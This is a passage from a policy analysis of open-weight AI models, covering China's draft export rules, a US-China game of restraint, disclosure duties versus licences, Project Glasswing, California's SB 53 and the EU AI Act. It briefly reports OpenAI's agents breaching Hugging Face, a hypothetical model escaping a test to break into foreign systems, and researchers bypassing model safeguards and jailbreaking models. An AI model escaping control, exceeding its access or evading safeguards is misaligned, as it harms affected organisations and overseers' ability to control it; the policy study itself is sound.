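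Open weights also have security benefits. Chinese banks, ministries and armed forces can run a published model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. American companies benefit too. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the breach by OpenAI's agents, because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

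The case for control is that an attacker could use a Chinese model against China. Webster also expects that if a Chinese model caused a catastrophe abroad, there would be recriminations like those over Covid. The scholar Huang Li wants to ban the publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find software vulnerabilities. Read literally, the ban on models that help find vulnerabilities would cover almost every good programming model. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026), thinks China may decide, as the United States did, that models like Claude Mythos are too dangerous to release, especially openly.

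Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will cause a clampdown, because China already monitors its internet so closely. He thinks a serious cyberattack might cause one, as might proof that a model had helped somebody design a pathogen. He also suggests that Chinese officials may feel they can wait, because their developers are roughly six months behind the Americans and any new danger should appear in the United States first. Waiting is reasonable for dangers that people notice quickly, but it would not help if the first sign of trouble came after a Chinese company had published a comparable model.

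### The October export rules

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Announcement No. 48 (2026), published by Xinhua, says 23 of them concern AI. Under the draft, a model becomes a restricted export if it meets any one of three tests, according to Rong Zhihui (2026), in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang:

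- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It is among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, enough to meet the second test. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used about a tenth of the computation specified in the first test, but Rong counts it among the world's top ten.

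However, the draft would hardly restrict open-weight releases. Xie and Huang (2026), in Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue*, report that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. A company that wanted to publish a restricted model would get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would let it export as soon as it reports. For open weights, this is closer to a duty to disclose than a requirement to get permission.

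The draft is odd as a safety measure because a Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on one foreign customer's machines, but only an automatic licence to give the same model to everyone in the world. The ministry cites safety, but the draft also covers solar panels, gene therapy and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), design technology for advanced AI chips. Keeping valuable technology under Chinese control was probably at least as important as preventing misuse.

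The draft bans the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and companies cannot get a licence for a banned export. Officials could stop a company from publishing a dangerous open-weight model if they applied the ban to general-purpose models that can write malware, but it would have little effect on such models if they applied it only to specialised hacking tools.

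Until the final version takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license any listed technology abroad. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account as saying that AI companies can carry on business as usual. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after registration became compulsory.

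Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final version by early December. Beijing has therefore not decided to restrict open weights since Webster wrote in August, but it now has a list of thresholds and a registration system. It would only have to stop granting licences automatically to turn these into a release licence. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the government's support for open models was not guaranteed to continue.

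### A two-country game

Each government might restrict its developers if it expected the other to do the same. Suppose the United States and China each have a developer ready to publish a model with the same dangerous capability. A country gains 2 points in customers and influence if its developer publishes, and its rival loses 3. In the last column of the table, each country also loses 4 points from attacks by criminals and terrorists once either model is public. Attackers need only one model, so the second does no further damage.

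| What the countries do | Result if nobody fears misuse | Result if misuse costs each country 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 each | 0 each |
| Both publish | −1 each | −5 each |
| Only one publishes | 2 for the publisher, −3 for the other | −2 for the publisher, −7 for the other |

Without misuse, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by publishing, whether the other holds back (2 rather than 0) or publishes too (−1 rather than −3). Both therefore publish, although both would prefer that neither did.

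Once misuse is counted, a country does better by holding back its model if it expects the other to do the same, because publishing alone would leave it 2 worse off. But if it expects the other to publish, it should publish too, since attackers will have a model anyway and publishing will at least win it some customers. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual restraint can now last without outside enforcement, but so can mutual publication, and the result depends on what each side expects of the other.

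A simple calculation shows how confident a country must be that the other will show restraint. Let g be its gain from publishing, m the harm it expects from misuse, and p the probability that the other country shows restraint. A country that shows restraint gives up g, and it avoids m only if the other does the same. Restraint is therefore worthwhile when p × m is greater than g, or p is greater than g/m. In the example, each country has to be more than 50% sure of the other. If the expected harm were 10 instead of 4, the threshold would be 20%. If m is smaller than g, restraint is not worthwhile even if the other country is certain to show it.

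If the expected harm from accidents in a country's own laboratories is greater than the gain from taking the risk, the country should restrain its developers whatever its rival does.

The United States and China are less alike than the countries in the example. Most leading American models are closed, so China would give up much more by agreeing not to publish weights. If g were 1 for the United States and 3 for China, with m at 4 for both, the United States would need to be 25% sure that China would comply, while China would need to be 75% sure of American compliance. A deal that also delayed sales of dangerous closed models would spread the burden more evenly.

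China may also expect less harm. Webster points out that China was already vulnerable to American sabotage and espionage, so a better hacking model may not change its position much. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to threaten China with the company's largest models, and that the United States has enough but already has stronger models. If Chinese officials share that view, m may be too low for any agreement until something frightens them.

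### Verifying restraint

Verification raises p by giving each side better evidence of what the other is doing. A ban on publishing certain models is fairly easy to monitor because anyone can download a new open-weight model and test it. American officials could learn of a Chinese breach within days, but by then the weights would be public.

To prevent a breach, the two governments would have to agree on which capabilities were too dangerous and how to measure them, test models before release, and trust each other's results. They would not need to inspect data centres. A developer could still pass weights privately to an army or a favoured company, and outsiders might never find out.

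A training agreement is much harder to verify because a secret training run leaves nothing for outsiders to download. Inspectors would have to know where all the large stocks of chips were and tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work, without learning the developer's trade secrets. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants government and industry to prototype the necessary technology, test it on real hardware, and build one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring foreign computing power without the other country's help. These methods still have to be developed, so a training agreement that depended on them could not start soon. Without such an agreement, the secret military training that Amodei fears could continue even if both countries stopped publishing dangerous weights.

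### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI but reached no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

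President Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

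None of these agreements limits what a developer may train or publish, but the incident channel could still be useful. If an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese company's systems, the US government could explain that it was an accident before the Chinese government treated it as an attack. Such a channel requires much less trust than a joint licence.

### Biological and cyber risks

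Cooperation is most promising on biological weapons, because a pandemic could kill people in both countries and developers give up little by preventing one. They can leave dangerous biology out of the training data and still sell a good programming model. If publishing the dangerous knowledge were worth 0.1 to a country and the expected harm were 10 on the same scale, the country would need only 1% confidence in the other's restraint to justify its own.

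The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent during the Cold War when both supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because neither wanted many more countries to have nuclear weapons. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry said it wanted to work with other countries against the spread of dangerous AI technology and the loss of control over it. Huang's proposal shows that at least some Chinese scholars are thinking about the same biological risks as American scholars.

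Sceptics can reply that even this would be difficult. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a virus may reveal which steps matter most, so neither government would want to share its best tests. Downloadable models may already contain enough information to help a novice. The two countries are also still in dispute over chips. IFP recommends both tighter chip controls to extend the American lead and joint guidelines with China, but Beijing may not want to discuss the guidelines while Washington is tightening the controls.

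Agreement on hacking is harder still because both governments hack foreign networks and gain from having the capability. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese attacks on American businesses afterwards, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. A similar agreement on AI might cover criminals' use of published models, which neither government wants, but it probably could not cover the governments' own use.

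### Developers in other countries

A deal between the United States and China would not bind anyone else. Mistral AI in France trains its own models and publishes many of them, and South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also have open-weight developers. Many other developers depend on American or Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. If the United States and China stopped publishing their strongest weights, these developers could keep modifying old models but would have no new ones to build on.

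Matching controls could therefore still gain time. If China matched an American hold, the time gained would depend on how far the best open-weight developer outside both countries lagged behind the frontier. Suppose Chinese models are four months behind and the best models from elsewhere are ten months behind. A twelve-month American hold would gain four months by itself, but ten if China matched it.

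The risk from other countries also makes a deal harder to reach. Let q be the probability that a developer elsewhere publishes an equally dangerous model. Restraint is worthwhile only if p × (1 − q) × m is greater than g. If g is 2 and m is 4, restraint is not worthwhile when q is above 50%, even if each country trusts the other completely. A deal might raise q, because a French or Korean company would have much more to gain from publishing if it no longer had to compete with Moonshot.

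The United States could pressure such developers through their chip supply. China could try to spread shared rules through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July with 29 founding members. But so far it has promised those members easier access to Chinese AI technology.

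## Whether disclosure duties lose less when coverage is partial

Even if China matched an American licence, developers in France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates would still not be covered. Such gaps may weaken a disclosure duty less than a licence, because one company's report is still useful when another company has filed none.

### Graceful degradation

Engineers say that a system degrades gracefully if it gets worse gradually as its parts fail. An airliner with two engines can still fly on one, but a chain fails completely when one link breaks.

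The same idea applies to a rule that some developers escape. Let B(c) be the harm the rule prevents when it covers a share c of the relevant developers. The share of its full-coverage value that remains is then:

r(c) = B(c) / B(1)

A rule degrades gracefully if r falls no faster than c, or only slightly faster. At 80% coverage, a rule that keeps 80% of its value meets this test, and one that keeps 20% does not. But r does not depend on how much the rule achieves at full coverage, so a rule that would prevent very little harm even then can still degrade gracefully.

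### The premises for disclosure

The argument that disclosure duties degrade gracefully has four premises:

1. A report from a leading developer shows what other developers' models will be able to do some months later.
2. Each developer that escapes the duty takes away one report and leaves the others as useful as before.
3. Reporting is cheap, so few developers will move abroad or give up a market to avoid it.
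4. Somebody who reads the reports can act on them in time.

Economic models of public goods can describe why a licence and a disclosure duty might respond so differently to a gap in coverage. Economists usually assume that the amount of a public good, such as a city's defence, is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added weakest-link goods, for which only the smallest contribution counts, and best-shot goods, for which only the largest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains the difference with city walls. The laziest builder determines how safe a city is if it has a single wall that is only as good as its lowest point, while the best builder does if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

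Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* points out that a single country would have enough reason to do it alone. Eradicating smallpox was closer to a weakest-link good, because the virus could have spread again from the last country that had it.

A licence against misuse also resembles a weakest-link good, because an attacker needs only one capable model and everyone's protection therefore depends on the least restricted of them. Knowledge of what AI can do is closer to a best-shot good, since defenders may learn most of what they need from one thorough report on the most capable model. Accident prevention is more like a sum, because each developer that takes more care reduces its own part of the risk.

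In Varian's analysis, adding people makes a system less reliable if it depends on its weakest link and more reliable if it depends on total effort. The weakest-link result fits the warning by Bernardi and colleagues that controlling which AI systems exist gets harder as the number of developers grows.

Hirshleifer also found that people undersupply best-shot goods especially badly when contributions are voluntary. A careful report costs its developer money and mostly benefits others, so even the best-placed company may not write one unless the law requires it. Varian summarises another of Hirshleifer's results, that providing a best-shot good efficiently generally takes contributions only from those who can make them most cheaply. A disclosure law could therefore exempt small developers at little loss, provided it covered the leaders. If it didn't reach the leading developer, the remaining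 reports would describe abilities that developer already had.

### Do the leaders' reports predict what others will build?

A recent forecast supports the claim that disclosure duties lose less when coverage is partial. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five months later. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests of both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the older ones. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Moonshot is only one of the many developers the forecast predicted, but the forecast still gave useful warning to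 defenders who believed it.

The leaders' reports reveal much less about how another developer will handle the same ability. A company the law doesn't cover might train its models carelessly, guard its weights badly or hide an escape from a test environment. If the danger comes from that company, the report that matters is its own, which the law doesn't require.

Outsiders can supply part of what a developer outside the duty's reach doesn't have to disclose. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. On 24 October Moonshot volunteered that it had reduced the next model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier noted at the time that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it released the weights.

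The December tests suggest that K3.1 Pro was still a strong attacker after the reduction. Moonshot's account may have been accurate, because the company had measured how well the model wrote exploits, and breaking into a network takes other skills too. But a defender who relied on that account alone would probably have underestimated the model.

Outside testers can examine only models they can use, so they cannot discover that a developer's unreleased model got onto the internet or that somebody stole its weights. A missing report is therefore harder to replace for accidents than for misuse.

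### Objections to relying on reports

Reporting costs little only if the law requires little. A company can publish a safety policy at almost no cost, but it needs staff and time to measure dangerous abilities, admit outside evaluators and investigate every serious incident. A frank report can also bring lawsuits or government action. The export order of June 2026 came after Amazon's researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. If officials respond to frank reports by blocking models, developers will have much the same reasons to avoid a disclosure duty as to avoid a licence, or they will write vague reports. Officials could promise not to use a report against the company that wrote it, but that would limit what they could do in the most alarming cases.

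A more basic objection is that a report does not stop anything, which is part of the reason Anthropic now wants more than transparency. The objection is correct for models that the government can reach. But a national licence does not stop the release of a foreign open-weight model either, and a warning is better than nothing. A strict licence might even leave officials knowing less if, as Gomes expects, it pushed users to unmonitored machines. He thinks subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more users visible to officials.

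Published details can also show rivals how to train a model to break into networks, or give criminals a list of unrepaired flaws. Software companies have long reduced the risk from unrepaired flaws by delaying publication. By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers first and the public 90 days later, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner. A disclosure law could similarly require a public statement of what a model can do and a confidential report for officials and the owners of vulnerable systems. But fewer people could then check the confidential report or act on it.

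### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose that, with full coverage, a licence prevents 100 units of harm and a disclosure duty prevents 30. Now suppose one developer in five escapes both rules.

| Rule | Full coverage | 80% coverage, attackers can switch models | 80% coverage, harm comes from accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Disclosure duty | 30 | 24 | 24 |

If the harm is misuse, most attackers switch to the uncovered developer's model. The licence keeps a value of 20 because some attackers lack the hardware or skill to use that model. Disclosure loses one report in five, so its value falls to 24, which makes it slightly better than the licence. If the harm is accidents at each developer, both rules keep 80% of their value, but the licence still prevents more than three times as much harm as disclosure.

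The smaller percentage loss does not by itself make disclosure better. A licence that lost three-quarters of its value, falling from 100 to 25, would still prevent slightly more harm than the disclosure duty.

Most real licences would address both kinds of harm. Let a be the share of the licence's full-coverage value that comes from preventing accidents. At 80% coverage, the licence is worth 80a + 20(1 − a), or 20 + 60a. This exceeds 24 when a is above about 7%, so on these numbers the licence is the better rule even if only a small share of its value comes from preventing accidents.

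Compliance costs can change that result. If obeying the licence costs 15 units and reporting costs 2, the licence is better only when a is above 28%. The calculation also assumes that every developer's report is equally useful. If the developer that escaped coverage would have supplied half of the useful information, the value of disclosure falls to 15, which is worse than the licence even in the misuse case. But if that developer is a follower whose abilities can already be predicted from the leaders' reports, disclosure keeps nearly all of its value of 30.

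### Adaptation buffers

The value of a warning depends on what people do with it. Helen Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer is the most developed account of how they might use one. The buffer is the period between when people learn of a dangerous ability and when it becomes widely available.

Toner distinguishes between policies that target the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, and policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, however cheap that capability becomes. A licence meant to prevent misuse targets a fixed capability, whereas a disclosure duty can target the frontier, where there are only a few large companies to watch.

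The buffer begins when defenders can clearly foresee an ability and ends when attackers can easily get it. If a report in January warns of an ability that a downloadable model gains in July, the buffer is six months. Better tests and forecasts lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, and a limited restriction on release can lengthen it by delaying its end. Toner favours both. As an early warning, she cites OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. She concludes that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

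UK AISI similarly treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

Toner admits that the buffer might be too short, because a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, or several dangers could arrive at once. She also excludes loss of control from her argument, because societies have long experience of adapting to powerful new tools but not to machines more capable than people.

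### Project Glasswing

Anthropic carried out something close to Toner's plan in 2026. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The company withheld the model from the public because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

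After the first month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic calls this an undercount because only some partners answered its survey. However, the total measures only how many flaws were found, and a flaw remains just as dangerous until someone repairs it.

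Repairs were much slower, at least in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) critically reviews the public ledger where Anthropic tracks its open-source findings. On 2 November the company claimed 37,966 findings but listed only 217 as fixed, 15 more than on 8 September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, attributes part of the gap to the slow work of checking each finding by hand. By early October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000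 candidates. It began sending unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them, which moved some of the checking to volunteers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

The ledger probably misses many repairs. At the rate of 15 fixes in eight weeks, maintainers would need about 49 years to deal with the 4,866 valid reports that Poireault says they had received. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. The ledger also leaves out the partners' own software, which paid engineers can repair without waiting for volunteers.

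VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of those 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Exaggeration could explain the low number, but so could the project's success, since flaws found early can be repaired before attackers use them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many of the flaws attackers would have found without Glasswing.

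### Information, access and delay

Some of the benefit came from information alone. Anthropic writes that the project prompted many other organisations to search their own code with models already on sale. Business customers used a new Anthropic security tool with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the tool's launch. A disclosure duty could produce a similar reaction by making the danger public.

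To find Mozilla's 271 flaws, its engineers needed Mythos Preview itself or somebody who would run it for them. A report that the model was good at finding flaws would not have shown them where the flaws were. Disclosure laws do not ordinarily require a developer to provide either the model or somebody to run it.

Holding the model back did not fix any flaws either, but it made the defenders' access valuable. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone without safeguards on 7 April, criminals could have used it to search Firefox for the same flaws while Mozilla was still working through them. The size of this benefit is uncertain because Anthropic's decision did not restrict other companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was almost as good at hacking by Epoch AI's index, though it had safeguards.

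The hold was also short. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release of such a model. A week later, nine weeks after the launch of Glasswing, it put Claude Fable 5 on sale, with classifiers that Amazon's researchers soon bypassed. A company can end a voluntary hold whenever it thinks its safeguards are good enough, while a legal hold would take that decision away from it.

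Defenders had longer before anyone could download a model with this ability. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, they had almost seven months, until Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro around 4 November. That was evidently enough time for large companies with early access to repair a lot of software. More people to check and repair flaws would have helped many volunteer maintainers more than another month's delay.

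### A short hold as a middle form

A time-limited hold combines parts of a licence and a disclosure duty. Before release, the developer reports what its model can do and gives selected defenders access. The developer can release the model when the hold ends, unless officials persuade a court to extend it. Unlike a licence, a hold does not require officials to declare the model safe, and a backlog at the agency does not delay the release.

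By the earlier calculation, a hold shorter than the lag gains its full length even if foreign developers ignore it. Partial coverage therefore costs it little if the uncovered developers are followers. Suppose a three-month hold adds 20 units to the 30 that disclosure is worth at full coverage, by giving defenders time for repairs. Suppose also that this extra value is proportional to the time gained. At 80% coverage, the hold is then worth:

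| Lag of the uncovered developer | Time gained | Value of reports | Value of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 months | 2 months | 24 | 13 | 37 |
| 3 months or more | 3 months | 24 | 20 | 44 |

A licence combined with the same reports and early access would gain at least as much time as the three-month hold. But if officials refused permission, the developer would lose all its sales rather than three months of them, so the hold's main advantage over a licence is its lower cost. The hold is worth adding to disclosure only if defenders will use the time.

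Three months would match the software industry's 90-day convention. The 30 days in the voluntary American review look short, because six weeks into Glasswing, maintainers had repaired only 75 of 530 reported flaws. A hold of either length would, like a release licence, have limited effect against biological weapons and accidents before release.

When a hold ends, defenders permanently lose their privileged access if the developer publishes the weights, but the developer of a closed model can go on treating users differently. Anthropic now offers vetted security teams three levels of access with progressively fewer safeguards. The Hacker News reports that in a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for users outside the programme, 46 at the basic defensive level, and none at the level for authorised penetration testers, where the model completed 34. Such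 tiers can preserve some of the defenders' advantage without delaying the model's sale, as long as the safeguards work and nobody publishes an equally good model.

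## What disclosure laws obtain from foreign and open-weight developers

The case for disclosure assumes that leading developers file useful reports and that those who file none are mostly followers. There is now some evidence on both assumptions. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August.

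### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining. A company that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the duties just before the bill passed:

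| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of each new model's risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |

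A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escapes its developer's control. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, about 0.0025% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

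The law defines deployment to include letting others copy or modify a model, so publishing weights counts. A developer need not count the risk from information that people can already get elsewhere, unless the only other source is another general-purpose AI model. OpenAI therefore could not leave a danger out of its assessment because Kimi K3 already gives the same answers.

The public sees only some of this information. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will send legislators a yearly summary of incidents that names no companies.

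The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, and most other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. OpenAI may not have had to report the breach at Hugging Face unless its agents had deceived OpenAI to get around the company's controls. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, note that earlier drafts set a much lower threshold and that the legislature removed a requirement for outside audits.

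### Chinese developers and the threshold

SB 53 makes no exception for foreign companies, but its computing threshold probably excludes most Chinese models. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that DeepSeek's autumn 2025 models fell below the threshold, although CAISI had found them much easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. CAISI could test them without a report from DeepSeek because the weights were available to download.

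The newer Chinese models are probably below the threshold too. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro took about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K3's total can be roughly estimated, since training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If Kimi K3 uses the same share of its 2.8 trillion parameters, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 185 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, twelve times as many as K2. Reinforcement learning could account for some of the missing operations, but probably not all of them.

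No Chinese developer is publicly known to have filed anything under SB 53 in 2026. The state would keep an incident report confidential, but large developers must publish their frameworks on their websites. The law's threshold probably excludes these companies, so the lack of filings is not evidence that they are defying it. California has not yet tested whether it can collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou.

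The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and the legislature would have to enact any change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law for years. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ might bring in Moonshot, and Alibaba's revenue would make it a large developer as soon as one of its models qualified. But a lower threshold would not help California enforce the law in China.

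### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 was stricter than SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the New York bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, and barred the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That ban would have made it more than a disclosure law. The bill also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, so it might have applied to a Chinese developer that had distilled an American model.

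Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The New York law's duties begin in January 2027, so there are no filings to examine yet. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

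### Who signed the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025, including OpenAI, Google and France's Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricted innovation. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code and said xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the list.

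Neither being foreign nor publishing weights explains who signed. Most of the large signatories are American, and Mistral, IBM and Google, which all signed, publish open-weight models. The American signatories have a large business in Europe to protect, whereas Chinese developers mostly reach Europeans through downloads that earn them nothing. Meta is an exception because it has many European customers but refused to sign.

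Chinese developers also stayed out of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026. The Chinese business site Huxiu names Lenovo as the only Chinese signatory and suggests that signing might provoke Beijing to restrict exports of frontier weights. That risk seems unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers didn't sign, because the export rules China drafted in October would license open releases automatically.

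### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models itself, as well as fine developers and order models off the market, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

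Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether any were Chinese. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but many had published very little and some nothing, so even companies that the law can easily reach do not always make the required disclosures.

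In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says the questions covered how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Both companies are based outside the EU but sell to Europeans. Euractiv reports that OpenAI had already notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. The EU therefore learned of an accident that SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report.

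The AI Office has little capacity to check what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that put the Office's safety unit at about 40 people. The article also reported that it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. In November three European organisations complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depended on what developers declared about themselves. They wanted the EU to verify those declarations, including how much computation developers had used.

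That figure matters most for a developer close to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro is 3% below the threshold, too close for an outsider to tell whether the model is covered. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter category if the model's capabilities justify it, so the EU could cover a Chinese model that falls below California's threshold.

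### What developers publish about dangerous capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing long reports on their models, including results from biological and hacking tests, before SB 53 required them to. The law has mostly made this practice compulsory for them, so they can no longer quietly stop.

Developers of open-weight models vary much more. *Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 policy review, compared the published practices of individual companies instead of scoring a sample. It found that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral had published a way to filter users' requests but no further tests of its models' capabilities. Meta is American and Mistral is French, so poor disclosure is not limited to Chinese developers.

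*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample, the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. It searched their model cards, the documents that describe each model, for words connected with safety. Almost all the models had a card, and 75% of the cards had fields for safety information. Words related to information security appeared in 288 cards, and words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in 256. Such words appeared more often in Meta's and Google's cards than in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how much safety information its card contained.

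These counts are a poor measure of testing for dangerous capabilities. One card might mention biological weapons only in a general warning, while another might report the results of a careful hacking test in a few words. The most-downloaded models also include many small ones that could do little harm. Qwen accounts for 19% of the sample, so the average depends partly on how thoroughly Alibaba documents minor versions. The study does show that a company's habits influence its disclosures more than demand from users does.

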